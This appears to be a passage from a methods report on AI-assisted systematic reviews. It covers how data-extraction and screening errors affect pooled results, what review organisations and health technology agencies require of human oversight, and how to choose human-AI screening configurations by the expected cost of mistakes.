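Extraction errors are common in published reviews. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* cites a study of 201 reviews of adverse events, which found at least one extraction error in 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews. Even a low error rate per number can produce such figures. Pooling the five hospital-stay trials requires 30 numbers, because each trial has two groups and each group needs an average, a standard deviation and a group size. Gartlehner and colleagues found a major error rate of 2.5% with AI assistance. At that rate, if errors are independent, 53% of meta-analyses of this size will contain at least one major error.

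Most of these errors have little effect on the pooled result. Mathes and colleagues describe a comparison of three reviews of the same eight studies. Between 8% and 42% of the extracted data were wrong, but the pooled relative risks differed by only 0.01 to 0.05. In the Cochrane group whose reviews a statistician checked, every data-handling error changed a summary result but none changed a conclusion. In the re-extraction of 27 meta-analyses, however, 70% of those with an error in at least one of the two trials checked also had an error in the pooled estimate.

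Findings in psychology are similar. *Reproducibility of individual effect sizes in meta-analyses in psychology* tried to recalculate 500 effect sizes from 33 meta-analyses and failed for almost half. Correcting them caused small or moderate discrepancies in 39% of the meta-analyses, but no pooled result gained or lost statistical significance. Some recalculations failed because the published report was too vague to check, so "almost half" overstates the number of wrong values.

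Scattered errors tend to cancel, because some make an effect look larger and others smaller. But many meta-analyses express results as standardised mean differences, which divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation, and entering the smaller standard error by mistake always exaggerates the effect. For trial E, this would raise the standardised difference from 0.23 to 1.13. *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility* examined the 20 most cited meta-analyses in strength and conditioning research and found statistical errors in 85% of them. Confusing standard errors with standard deviations accounted for 60% of all standardised differences above 3.0.

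A few errors in a meta-analysis can produce a statistically significant result. *Inflated effect estimates for vitamin D supplementation are driven by common meta-analytical errors* reanalysed a published meta-analysis that had calculated effect sizes inconsistently and counted one placebo group twice. After correction, the effect was much smaller and no longer statistically significant.

### AI mistakes followed to the pooled result

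Few studies have followed AI output as far as the pooled result. Cao and his team reran 12 Cochrane reviews with otto-SR, using models that have since been replaced by newer ones. In the new meta-analyses, the effect became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. Using a different set of studies and data thus changed the findings of a quarter of the reviews. These changes don't measure the harm from AI mistakes, because people had already checked the output.

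*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. It describes a system that goes from a research question to a finished meta-analysis, and tests it without human corrections. The system ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, took half an hour and cost about $1.50. The paper compares its output with a human meta-analysis, led by one of the same researchers, of whether messages written by language models persuade people better than other messages, such as those written by humans. Results are in Hedges' g, a standardised mean difference corrected for small samples.

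| | Human meta-analysis | AutoSynthesis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 7 | 8 |
| Effect estimates | 12 | 20 |
| Pooled effect (g) | 0.020 | 0.143 |
| 95% interval | −0.048 to 0.093 | 0.059 to 0.226 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues call the conclusions broadly similar because the estimates differ by less than 0.20, a tolerance from earlier reanalysis work. But the human review found no clear difference in persuasiveness, while the AI's result favours language models. The intervals overlap only between 0.059 and 0.093.

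The system recovered five of the seven human-selected studies. It failed to find one of the other two and could not obtain the full text of the second. It also added three studies: one was ineligible, one appeared after the human search, and one was a preprint from a site the human team had not searched. Part of the gap therefore reflects legitimate differences in the evidence. The researchers attribute the gap mainly to which studies the system found, but the extracted numbers differed too. The seven effect sizes that appear in both analyses had a correlation of only 0.69. The test covered one topic and used one small model, so it can't show how often such reversals occur.

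In *Artificial Intelligence in Systematic Reviews*, Bishop, Sanderson and colleagues at York Health Economics Consortium, a consultancy, examined what a review would lose if an AI wrongly excluded articles at full text. In 2025 they ran the AI reviewer in EasySLR, a commercial tool, on three completed reviews. It wrongly excluded 13, 2 and 14 records, including the main publications of 17 studies. The researchers judged that 12 of these studies could have affected the results, because each covered a unique population, reported an outcome or time point that no other study did, or contradicted the other findings. This is a much higher share than the search studies would suggest, but the researchers counted any possible influence and did not recalculate pooled estimates.

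*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* is a similar example with simpler automation. It screened 1,743 records with a fixed set of rules, then applied a second procedure and examined the 250 disagreements between the two. This recovered three eligible studies, two of which were among the more consequential in the review.

### Scattered and concentrated omissions

If a process misses studies at random, the pooled estimate becomes less precise but is still right on average. The search shortcuts roughly fit this pattern. Marshall and colleagues found no evidence that any of them biased results towards or against treatment, and the abbreviated searches in Ewald and colleagues' study mainly increased the standard errors, by 2–6%.

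Omission is systematic when the chance of missing a study depends on something related to its result. Suppose 20 equally precise trials measure hospital stay. The 15 in English show an average saving of 0.5 days and the 5 in other languages show 0.1, so the overall average is 0.4. If an AI misses four trials at random, the expected average is still 0.4. If all four are in other languages, the average rises to 0.48. Recall is 80% and the standard error grows by about 12% in both cases, so the bias can't be detected from either figure. With ten times as many trials in the same proportions, the confidence interval would be narrower, but the biased average would still be 0.48.

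AutoSynthesis pooled 20 estimates from persuasion studies and found an advantage for language models of 0.14. The eight estimates on health averaged −0.02, the seven on politics 0.18, and the five on general persuasion 0.33. A system that missed the health studies would have reported an advantage of roughly 0.2 to 0.3.

Missing studies can also do harm without changing the average result if they are concentrated in one group. If a review misses every trial in people over 75, the pooled estimate might barely change, but a surgeon can no longer use the review to judge whether the result applies to an 80-year-old. If the same number of missed trials were spread across all age groups, the review would still have some evidence for each.

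AI errors seem likely to cluster in certain kinds of studies or results. According to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, extraction performance drops markedly on non-English texts. The classifier for randomised trials disproportionately missed older trials, and one research programme found AI extraction less complete for non-significant results. In the five-trial example, only trial A has a statistically significant result. If the AI dropped the other four, the estimate would rise from 0.38 to 0.50 days.

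This clustering limits how far the reassuring results from search shortcuts apply to AI. Ewald and colleagues point out that large, influential trials tend to appear in the main databases, so a short search is more likely to find them. An AI screener may also do better with large trials if their abstracts are clearer, but its mistakes depend on a study's wording and language as well as where it appeared.

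### How losses add up across stages

A study has to pass several stages before its result enters the synthesis. If abstract screening keeps 98% of the relevant studies, full-text screening keeps 98% and data extraction captures 95% of their results, the share that reaches the synthesis is

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.91

About 182 of the 200 relevant studies in the worked example would contribute to the review, although no stage loses more than 5%. Searches that miss studies would reduce the number further.

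The multiplication assumes that failures at different stages are independent, so a study that was hard to screen is no harder to extract than any other. If the same badly written articles cause failures at every stage, the losses overlap and as many as 95% of the results could survive. If each stage fails on different studies, the share falls to 91.0%, compared with 91.2% under independence. With success rates this high, independence is close to the worst case. However, overlap concentrates the losses in one kind of study.

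In *meta-pipe*, which describes an AI system for the whole review process, Lin and Yeh (2026) apply the same arithmetic to ten stages. At 95% accuracy per stage, only 60% of items would pass through without an error. They consider this far too pessimistic because people correct some errors along the way, the statistical stages run ordinary code that introduces no language-model errors, and a wrongly excluded study is missing but doesn't cause further mistakes. In the three-stage example, if people caught half of the losses at each stage, the final share would rise from 91% to about 96%.

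Lin and Yeh have no validation data for their system. DESTINY's open questions still include how errors compound across tasks, how they affect a review's results, and how the final result should account for uncertainty about AI accuracy. The 95% interval around a pooled estimate reflects uncertainty in the included data but does not allow for studies an AI may have missed.

### What readers will do with the answer

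An evidence map shows which questions researchers have studied, often as a grid of treatments and outcomes. It usually contains no pooled estimate, so wrong effect sizes matter little, but an error in a descriptive field puts a study in the wrong cell. Missing one of 40 studies in a cell is harmless, but missing a cell's only study creates a false gap, and a funder might then pay for a trial that someone has already done.

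Rapid reviews give up some reliability for speed. A single person often screens the abstracts, and the *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) suggests an AI second reviewer could reduce the risk of missing studies. Marshall and colleagues consider a PubMed-only search reasonable for urgent questions if readers can accept a 10% risk that the main odds ratio changes by more than 20%. They favour fuller methods for national guidelines and drug licensing.

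A living review adds new studies as they appear. It may start with only two or three trials, each with a large weight, so early mistakes can change the results a lot. Later trials can reduce this effect. If the team missed trial A but a trial of the same size with the same result appeared a year later, the update would restore the original conclusion. A systematic mistake lasts longer, because an unchanged AI will probably repeat it at every update.

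An error matters most to a clinical guideline when it moves the estimate across the threshold at which the panel would change its advice, even if the error is small. Suppose a panel recommends a weight-loss programme only if it shortens the stay by at least 0.25 days. If the review misses trial A, the estimate falls from 0.38 to 0.20 days, and the panel does not recommend the programme. If every trial had shown a saving about three days larger, the panel would give the same advice whichever single trial the review missed.

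Marshall and colleagues cite a survey in which 556 guideline developers and policy makers said how much risk of a wrong answer they would accept from a rapid review. The median was 10%, and the middle half of the answers ranged from 5% to 15%. A more recent survey asked about error rates rather than the consequences of errors.

Flemyng (2025), in *Understanding expectations for evidence synthesis when using AI*, reports 92 people's answers to the newer survey. For work done with AI, respondents expected 85–92.5% for screening recall, 90–95% for tagging studies with categories, 95% for data extraction and 90% for risk of bias. They expected more accurate searching and screening in systematic reviews than in other types of review, but the pattern was less clear for later stages.

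These figures are a weak basis for a standard. The online form was open for a month to anyone interested in evidence synthesis and AI, so the 92 self-selected respondents may not represent review authors or the people who use reviews. Some were unsure what precision and recall meant in the questions, and the expectations for tagging exceeded what is currently feasible. Respondents also supported AI provided its errors didn't affect a review's findings or conclusions, which a recall target can't guarantee. Even at 95% recall, above the range they gave for screening, random misses would leave the largest trial out of the five-trial review one time in twenty.

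## What review organisations require of human oversight

Review organisations hold authors responsible for what the AI does and ask for human oversight, usually without specifying how much. They have not agreed on how accurate an AI must be. Teams have to work out for themselves which configurations the rules allow.

### The joint position statement

In November 2025, Cochrane, JBI, the Campbell Collaboration (which publishes reviews of social policy) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence issued a joint *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane and 12 colleagues wrote it for authors who publish with any of the four organisations. It covers every kind of automation, from fixed rules to language models, so it also applies to Cochrane's classifier for randomised trials.

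Authors remain responsible for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must show that AI will not compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and they should use it with human oversight. They must also report any AI that "makes or suggests judgements", such as eligibility decisions, extracted data or risk-of-bias ratings, but they usually need not report a spelling checker.

| Duty | Compatible configurations | What the team would need to show |
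|---|---|---|
| Take responsibility | All three | Who answers for the review |
| Preserve rigour | All three, if the evidence is good enough | Arbitration: how often both judges miss the same study. Monitoring: the AI's recall. Collaboration: the reviewer's catch rate |
| Report AI judgements | All three | What the AI decided and what it only suggested |
| Keep human oversight | All three, but unclear if nobody samples the AI's decisions | Which decisions people examined |

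The last column is an inference from how each configuration fails. Flemyng and colleagues do not distinguish between configurations, and they set no minimum share of decisions that people must check. They advise authors to consider who will use the review, how much risk of a wrong conclusion is tolerable and how to reduce that risk. A framework to guide those choices was still in preparation when they wrote.

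They also leave open whether an AI can replace one of the two people that Cochrane's standards require for eligibility decisions. Cochrane treats a second person as desirable but not mandatory for screening abstracts, so the question matters mainly for the final decision on each study, where a human paired with an AI would not meet the rule as written. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, has a stricter standard, under which two people perform every selection step independently. The joint statement suggests using an AI as the second reviewer in rapid reviews, but there the AI joins a person who would otherwise screen alone.

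Cochrane's later explanation of "human oversight" is permissive. In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng says that review authors who meet the other three expectations automatically meet this one, because oversight is essentially a conscious and justified decision to use AI. On that reading, a team could do all its overseeing before the AI starts, then accept 9,320 exclusions without checking any of them. But Flemyng also lists "no monitoring or auditability" as a reason to reject a tool. The team must therefore be able to audit the AI's decisions, though it is unclear whether the team must actually audit them.

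### How RAISE tells teams to assess a tool

The detailed guidance behind the joint statement is called RAISE (Responsible AI use in Evidence Synthesis). Thomas and Hair describe its development in *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*. The organisers ran an online survey that drew 164 responses, posted a first version in September 2024 and expanded it to three papers in 2025. More than 30 people from review organisations around the world joined as authors, and by April 2026 they had submitted the papers to a journal. The four organisations support RAISE's aims but don't require review authors to follow every recommendation.

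The paper on selecting tools contains a "responsible handover framework" with five domains. The questions below come from Flemyng and Lenkewitz's *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*. The applications to the weight-loss review are invented.

| Domain | Main questions | In the weight-loss review |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Does the intended use match the task? Is the level of oversight appropriate? | A tool designed to rank abstracts may not be safe for excluding them |
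| Training and test data | Do the data resemble this review? Did the developers keep test data separate? | Good results on drug trials may not carry over to diet programmes |
| Validation and performance | Are the tests published, detailed and good enough? Could performance change? | A test of last year's model may not apply to this year's |
| Usability | Does the team have the skills, money and support? | Someone has to write and test the prompt |
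| Transparency and licences | Are the terms acceptable? Will the company train on uploaded content? | The team may not have the right to upload journal articles |

Flemyng and Lenkewitz explain why test data must be separate by comparing two medical students. Kai scored 95% after seeing a leaked copy of the exam, while Ren scored 68% without cheating. Ren's score is the better measure of knowledge. Testing a language model on published reviews creates a similar problem, because its training data may have included the answers.

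The assessment ends in one of three decisions. A team should proceed if researchers have validated the tool for the proposed use, the evidence is strong and the limitations are manageable. It should proceed with mitigations if the tool is promising but the evidence has gaps, or if the risks are moderate and manageable. It should not proceed if validation is missing or weak, if too little is known about how the tool works, or if the team cannot reduce the risks enough.

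Flemyng says that all tools based on language models currently belong in the middle category. She also says that performance claims supported only by the developer's own studies may be a reason to stop. Applied strictly, this criterion would exclude quite a few tools, because vendors and consultancies produced many of the published comparisons.

### Validating a tool and verifying its answers

The usual safeguard when a review uses a language model is either validation within the review or human verification. Validation tests whether the tool works well enough on that review, for example by having people screen 500 records and comparing the AI's decisions with theirs. Verification checks whether the tool's outputs are correct, as when a reviewer opens each article to confirm the infection count that the AI extracted.

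In human-AI collaboration, a person verifies each output, whereas monitoring depends mainly on validation. In arbitration, a person verifies only disputed answers, so the team still needs validation to estimate how often the judges agree on a wrong answer.

Flemyng and Lenkewitz assign screening, extraction and quality assessment to validation, and drafting and search translation to verification. Flemyng's own article lets users of language models choose between the two. In the worked example, verifying every screening exclusion would take 78 hours, which removes most of the saving. Validation is quicker, but a random pilot of 500 records would contain only about 10 relevant ones, too few to show that recall is high.

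Flemyng and Lenkewitz also give an example of choosing the human role. A team is preparing a living review for national policy on the health effects of climate change, under considerable time pressure. If the AI performs acceptably at abstract screening, it could make the decisions, with disagreements flagged and every decision open to audit. Otherwise it should only make suggestions. The first arrangement would be human monitoring with some arbitration, and the second would be human-AI collaboration.

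Teams that use collaboration as the fallback for a weaker AI assume that reviewers will correct its errors. Suppose the AI in the worked example had a recall of 0.80 instead of 0.95, so that it excluded 40 relevant records. A reviewer who caught half of those errors and rejected 2% of its correct inclusions would miss about 23 studies, compared with 20 if she worked without the AI. A tool that is too inaccurate to decide alone may also be too inaccurate to make suggestions, unless the team has evidence that reviewers catch most of its errors.

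### Health technology assessment agencies

Health technology assessment agencies advise health systems on which treatments to pay for. Drug companies include systematic reviews in their submissions to these agencies, so the agencies' rules apply to reviews written by organisations with a financial interest in the findings.

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) states in *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* that companies should use AI only where it has demonstrable value, and that it should augment human involvement, not replace it. Companies must declare their use of AI, explain why they chose the method and describe the human input. The submitting organisation remains accountable for everything it sends.

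NICE explains augmentation as "having a capable and informed human in the loop", which could describe any of the three configurations. Its example is careful technical and external validation, which happens before or alongside the work and doesn't require a person to check each decision. NICE also wants companies to present more explainable and common methods first if these could give robust results. For a systematic review, a strict reader could take this to mean conventional double screening, with AI as a supplement. But the rule covers all kinds of evidence, including statistical models, and NICE doesn't say what it means for screening.

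NICE last reviewed the statement on 15 August 2024 and had not revised it two years later, but changes are likely. Sonabend-Friend (2026), in *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE*, describes plans to update the guidance using in-house experiments, living systematic reviews and outside consultation. He lists AI agents that complete a whole literature review without human intervention as a future possibility, which would be hard to reconcile with the current rule against replacing humans.

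Canada's Drug Agency (2025) adopted all of NICE's positions with small changes. It repeats the wording on augmentation and accountability, and says AI should be used only when its risks are adequately mitigated. The law firm Smart & Biggar reports that in July 2026 the agency added guidance on using AI to extract information from health records. This guidance does not cover systematic reviews but is more specific about the human role. According to McCool, in *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA*, the agency expects active oversight throughout the work instead of "cursory sign off" at the end. It also asks for details that would be useful in a review, such as how people adjudicated the extracted data and what expertise they had.

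In the United States, a committee is updating the 2011 standards for systematic reviews in the National Academies' *Finding What Works in Health Care*. Its task includes "appropriate use and human oversight of AI", and it must also examine how existing standards, particularly those based on consensus, affect time, resources and rigour. That could lead it to reconsider how much double review is justified. The update was still in progress in April 2026, when Thomas and Hair presented RAISE to the committee and proposed RAISE's four expectations as a basis for the new standards. If the committee adopts them unchanged, American reviewers will face the same uncertainty about how much oversight is enough.

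### Two more specific proposals

*ARISMA* ties the AI's role in abstract screening to how well it has performed and what the review is for.

| Tier | What the AI may do | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Rank or label records before people screen them | Human-AI collaboration |
| Moderate trust | Recommend exclusions for people to check | Human-AI collaboration, possibly monitoring later |
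| High consequence, such as a review for a guideline | Act as second reviewer, prefilter or ranking tool | Human arbitration if it is the second reviewer |

To qualify for each permitted use of AI, a team must test it on the review at hand, and test it again if the model, prompt, criteria or mix of records changes. During full-text screening, people must agree on every final exclusion.

The wording of the tiers is less clear than the table. In one passage, people check every recommended exclusion until the AI reaches a recall that the team set in advance, which implies that they may stop afterwards. In another, people always decide whether an exclusion stands. The high-consequence tier is similarly unclear, because people are supposed to keep the exclusion decision but the AI may act as a "prefilter", which could exclude records that nobody reads. A team that says it followed *ARISMA* must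 therefore also explain what people did.

*ARISMA* is a set of guidelines proposed by two researchers at the University of Southern Denmark, who refined them in interviews with 21 specialists. The interviews did not test whether teams that follow the guidelines produce better reviews. A conference accepted the proposal for presentation in October 2026.

*PRISMA-LLM* covers reporting and does not prescribe a human role. Under its item on oversight, authors should state who reviewed the AI's outputs, what proportion was checked independently, how the team handled disagreements and corrections, and who kept final responsibility. Under a related item, they should report the errors, corrections and audit results.

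The case for such a checklist comes from an analysis of 888 papers about automating reviews. Among papers published since 2023, 38% of those that used software products reported no evaluation, compared with 9% of those that used language models. The researchers caution that an evaluation may exist elsewhere, such as in a product report. Despite its name, *PRISMA-LLM* is not an official extension of PRISMA. Its two developers have not yet put it through a formal consensus process or tested it with users.

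### What a methods statement should contain

Many reviews could truthfully include a sentence like "We used an AI tool to assist with screening, under human oversight." It gives the reader almost no information about which errors people could have caught. The following statement, with numbers based on the worked example, is much more useful:

> AB and a language model (version, dates and prompt in the appendix) separately screened all 10,000 titles and abstracts. AB could not see the model's decisions. Both kept 195 records, both excluded 8,846, and they disagreed on 959. CD settled the disagreements without knowing which decision was the model's, and kept 72 of those records. EF then reread a random 500 of the 8,846 joint exclusions, mixed with 50 kept records, without seeing any earlier decisions, and judged none of the 500 relevant. If EF made no mistakes, this result is compatible with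 up to 51 relevant records among the joint exclusions. AB and CD take responsibility for the final selection.

A reader can tell that this is human arbitration with an audit, that one person read every record and that nobody reread about 8,300 of the joint exclusions. Small changes to the text would describe a very different process. If AB had seen the model's decisions, this would have been human-AI collaboration. If AB had read only the records the model kept, the model alone would have decided its exclusions, with EF's audit as the only human check.

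Existing templates cover most, but not all, of these details. The version in the joint statement had no separate line for human oversight. Cochrane has since added one for reporting the degree of oversight, with reviewing, verifying or overriding outputs as examples.

| Detail | Cochrane's newer template | *ARISMA* | *PRISMA-LLM* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| What share they checked | Not explicitly | For data extraction | Yes |
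| Whether they saw the AI's answer first | No | Not explicitly | Not explicitly |
| How they settled disagreements | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |

The main gap is that review authors don't have to report whether the checker was blinded to the AI's answer. Under *PRISMA-LLM*, they report what proportion of outputs someone "independently checked", but they could use that phrase for a colleague who looked at the AI's answer and agreed with it. Under *ARISMA*, they report whether the AI acted as a ranker, second screener or exclusion recommender, which strongly suggests what the person saw but doesn't settle it. Authors could make this clear with one extra sentence in the methods section.

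### Can sign-off become a formality?

A rule that a person must approve every AI decision may change very little, because the team can report that a human approved every decision whether or not she read the abstracts. Suppose a reviewer has to sign off the AI's 9,320 exclusions in the worked example. If she reads every abstract, which takes 78 hours, she will recover about nine of the 10 missed studies, provided her errors are independent of the AI's. If the software lets her approve 100 exclusions at a time and she spends a minute on each batch, she will finish in about an hour and a half and probably recover none.

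Automation bias and deadlines make a cursory check more likely. Approving exclusions without properly checking them can also do harm, because colleagues who believe the check was done may decide that an audit is unnecessary. If a reader later finds a missing trial, the reviewer who signed is blamed for an error she had no realistic chance of noticing.

Defenders of sign-off can reply that it serves purposes besides accuracy. Someone has to answer for mistakes, declare any financial interest in the tool and decide whether to stop using it. An agency such as NICE also needs to know whom to ask when a submission looks wrong. These reasons hold even if the AI is more accurate than the person who signs. Authors may also choose a better-tested tool if they know they will have to defend the result, although the effect of this on reviews seems untested.

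The reply makes a convincing case for accountability, but it doesn't justify approving items one by one. NICE holds the submitting organisation accountable for the whole submission, and the joint statement does the same for a review's authors. Neither requires a signature on each abstract. If the purpose is to catch errors, the team needs a check that finds them. Planted errors would test this better than signatures, and the team should report how long the check took and how many decisions it changed.

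If oversight is meant to ensure accountability, the people who sign off on a review need enough information to explain what happened and enough authority to intervene. *ARISMA* recommends keeping a log of important AI failures, such as missed studies, invented data and unexplained changes after a model update, with dated reasons for every change to the prompt or tool. An author who never saw a particular exclusion could use this log to find out which model made it, whether other decisions have the same problem and which records need screening again.

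## Choosing a configuration by the cost of mistakes

Review organisations leave teams to decide how much human checking is enough. One way to decide is to measure work and mistakes in the same unit. A team that would spend up to 20 hours to avoid missing one relevant study can count each missed study as 20 hours. It then adds these hours to the hours of work each configuration takes and chooses the configuration with the lowest total.

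### The expected-loss rule

The total cost of a configuration is

C = H + L₁E₁ + L₂E₂ + …

H is the number of human hours. Each E is the expected number of uncaught errors of one kind, such as missed studies or wrong outcome data, and each L is the loss, in hours, from one such error. Errors that someone catches later count towards H instead. For example, a wrongly included abstract adds five minutes of full-text reading to H.

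To choose between two configurations, a team can work out the price of each study saved. If A takes more hours than B but misses fewer studies, A is the better choice when

L > (hours for A − hours for B) / (studies missed by B − studies missed by A)

The team therefore only needs to judge whether L is above or below this figure. One way to estimate L is to multiply the chance that missing a study changes the review's conclusion by the harm of a wrong conclusion, measured in hours of work. If the chance is 2% and the team considers a wrong conclusion as bad as losing 1,000 hours, L is 20 hours.

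The rule uses averages, which can hide a severe failure in a single review. For example, an AI with good average recall might miss 68 of the 200 studies in one review out of ten. If that is much worse than missing the same total number of studies spread evenly across the ten reviews, the team should add a minimum-performance condition. It could require 95% confidence that recall in its own review is at least 90%, reject every configuration that fails, and apply the rule to the rest.

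The CESAR researchers have published the limits at which they will drop a tool, which are an example of minimum conditions. In a more recent version from Flemyng, the minimum extraction recall rises from 90% to 92%, the value that the upper end of the interval must reach falls from 98% to 97%, and the interval limit for major errors falls from 2.5% to 2%. According to Gartlehner, the team based the recall limits on the 25th and 75th percentiles of what surveyed users expected. Using the upper end of the interval keeps promising tools in the study until the evidence against them is clear, but a team that wants to protect its own review should look at the lower end.

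### Comparing the configurations

The table applies the rule to abstract screening in the 10,000-record example. The hours include 30 seconds for each abstract decision and five minutes for each wrongly included full text. They leave out the relevant full texts, which someone has to read anyway, and the time to write and test a prompt. As before, φ is the correlation between two judges' errors and c is the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer catches. Under collaboration, the reviewer also wrongly reverses 2% of the AI's correct suggestions.

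| Configuration | Abstract decisions | Wrong inclusions | Hours | Studies missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two AIs and a human arbiter, φ = 0.6 | 380 | 322 | 30 | 7.0 |
| AI alone | 0 | 490 | 41 | 10.0 |
| Monitoring with a 500-record audit | 500 | 490 | 45 | 9.5 |
| Human, AI and an arbiter, φ = 0 | 10,959 | 71 | 97 | 3.8 |
| Human, AI and an arbiter, φ = 0.3 | 10,672 | 197 | 105 | 6.9 |
| Collaboration, c = 0.9 | 10,000 | 235 | 103 | 4.8 |
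| Collaboration, c = 0.5 | 10,000 | 431 | 119 | 8.8 |
| Human and AI, one vote keeps a record, φ = 0 | 10,000 | 956 | 163 | 1.0 |
| Two humans and an arbiter, φ = 0 | 20,967 | 71 | 181 | 5.6 |

(An auditor who wrongly flags some irrelevant records would add about two hours to monitoring.)

Human-AI arbitration takes 52 hours more than monitoring and keeps 5.7 more studies, which is about nine hours per additional study. If errors are correlated at φ = 0.3, this rises to about 23 hours. It would rise only to 20 if just the wrong exclusions were correlated, but correlated wrong inclusions also add full texts to read.

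Two AIs with a human arbiter do better than monitoring on both measures. The second AI and the arbiter remove about a third of the wrong inclusions, which saves more time than arbitration takes. The audit recovers only half a study on average, so it is mainly useful for detecting when the AI is doing badly.

If the human and AI err independently, only three of these options can have the lowest total loss. Two AIs and an arbiter are best when a missed study counts as a loss of less than about 21 hours. Conventional human-AI arbitration is best only in the very narrow range between 21 and 23.5 hours. Above that, keeping every record that either judge votes to include is best.

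Arbitration takes less time and misses fewer studies than collaboration in both matching pairs of rows (φ = 0 with c = 0.9, and φ = 0.3 with c = 0.5). Collaboration looks better if one compares its c = 0.9 row with arbitration's φ = 0.3 row, but those rows don't match, because a correlation of 0.3 would by itself cut the catch rate to about half.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

| Change to the example | What happens |
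|---|---|
| Human and AI errors have φ = 0.3 | Human-AI arbitration misses about as many studies as two AIs and an arbiter, and takes 75 hours longer |
| The two AIs' errors have φ = 0.88 instead of 0.6 | Two AIs and an arbiter miss 9.1 studies, and saving a study by switching to human-AI arbitration costs 11 hours instead of 21 |
| Each dispute takes five minutes to settle | Human-AI arbitration takes 169 hours, more than letting one vote keep a record |
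| The AI's suggestions cut reading time to 20 seconds per abstract | Collaboration with c = 0.9 takes 75 hours and beats human-AI arbitration if a missed study costs less than 22 hours |
| The AI's recall is 99% | Human-AI arbitration misses more studies than the AI alone |

(Except where stated, human and AI errors are independent.)

The choice of configuration also depends on how many records the search returns. Replacing one of two human screeners with an AI saves about 83 hours on 10,000 records. If writing and testing the prompt takes 20 hours, the team saves time only when the search returns more than about 2,400 records.

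The time needed to settle disputes is easy to overlook, but it changed the ranking of screening methods in a real review. *Use of cost-effectiveness analysis to compare the efficiency of study identification methods* (Shemilt, Khan and colleagues, 2016) costed four ways of screening 12,477 records for a review of medical education in British general practice. The review team had used one of them, keeping every record that either of two reviewers wanted to keep, and the paper estimated what would have happened under the other three.

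| Screening method | Cost (2013 prices) | Eligible reports found |
|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers, one vote keeps a record | £73,272 | 169 |
| Two reviewers who settle disagreements | £75,139 | 169 |
| One reviewer | £53,018 | 168 |
| One reviewer with machine-learning ranking, stopping at 95% recall | £37,860 | 161 |

Settling disagreements about abstracts would have saved the team from reading 295 full texts, or about 69 hours of staff time, but the discussions would have taken 90 hours. When the researchers halved the discussion time, the ranking of the two methods reversed. In the worked example, the one-vote rule likewise takes less time than arbitration only if settling a dispute takes more than about 4.6 minutes, the average full-text reading time saved by settling it.

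The paper compares every method with the cheapest one and puts the average cost per report saved at £2,165 for one reviewer and £4,427 for the one-vote rule. But moving from one reviewer to two under the one-vote rule cost £20,254 more and saved only one more report. The review's main quantitative and qualitative syntheses used none of the nine reports that the two cheaper methods missed, so L would have been small.

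The comparison has two weaknesses. The one-vote rule has perfect recall because the reports it found are the reference standard. The machine-learning method stops at exactly 95% recall, a point the team could have identified only in hindsight.

### Covidence's decision matrix

Covidence uses a decision matrix to decide which AI features to release, and doesn't convert mistakes into hours. The company first rates the worst-case impact of an error as none, moderate or catastrophic. Wrongly excluding a relevant study counts as catastrophic, while extracting a wrong but non-critical value counts as moderate. The company then considers how much control the reviewer has.

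| Human oversight | What happens | Nearest configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The AI may sort the records, but the reviewer makes every decision | Human screening in a ranked order |
| Decide | The AI makes a suggestion and the reviewer accepts or rejects it | Human-AI collaboration |
| Oversee | The AI decides first and the reviewer audits | Human monitoring |

A matrix of error impact and oversight level sets how well the AI has to perform, from very low to very high. Covidence's *How we evaluate AI models for evidence synthesis* defines medium performance as that of two independent reviewers working to consensus. Human arbitration has no obvious place in the matrix, because none of the three oversight levels describes a reviewer who judges a record without seeing the AI's answer.

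In one of Covidence's two examples, a feature suggests who sponsored a study and shows supporting quotations. The company rated the impact of an error as moderate and the oversight as "decide", so the feature needed medium performance, which the company set at 80–85% for precision and recall. On 107 studies, precision was 92.2% (interval 88.6–95.7%) and recall was 100%, and Covidence released the feature.

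The other feature would have excluded records automatically before people screened the rest. The impact of its mistakes would be catastrophic and the level of oversight was "oversee", so it needed very high performance. Covidence set the minimum recall at 98%, based on a survey of its users. Mean recall was 98.6%, but recall in individual reviews ranged from 65.7% to 100%, and the company withheld the feature. Covidence says it could not reliably predict which reviews would have low recall, because performance depended heavily on how teams had written their eligibility criteria.

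Under the expected-loss rule, a team would often decline the screening feature even if every review got the average recall. Covidence estimated that the feature would reduce manual screening by about 18%. In the worked example, that is 1,800 abstracts, or 15 hours of work with one reviewer and 30 with two. At 98.6% recall, the team would lose 2.8 studies and save between 5 and 11 hours per lost study. At 65.7%, it would lose 69 studies and save less than half an hour per lost study. A team that values a study at 20 hours would therefore decline the feature at either level of recall.

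The matrix is a sensible way for a company to screen features for thousands of users, but a review team still has to check the ratings against its own review question. At 92.2% precision, about eight sponsorship suggestions in 100 are wrong. These errors hardly matter in most reviews, but they could change the answer in a review of whether industry-funded trials report larger benefits. Similarly, Covidence's claim that sorting records has no material impact on the conclusions holds only if the team reads the whole list.

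Covidence holds AI to a higher standard than people because an AI can repeat the same misunderstanding across many records, while human errors tend to vary more. Repeated errors are a reason to set a minimum-performance condition as well as an average one. The company also says the lower bound of performance matters more than the mean when judging whether a model is safe to use.

### Severity multiplied by likelihood

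A more familiar approach to risk is to multiply the severity of an error by its likelihood. *Risk–Benefit Assessment Tool for Using AI in Evidence Syntheses*, an online calculator, uses the formula

Net score = Benefit − (Severity × Likelihood ÷ 5)

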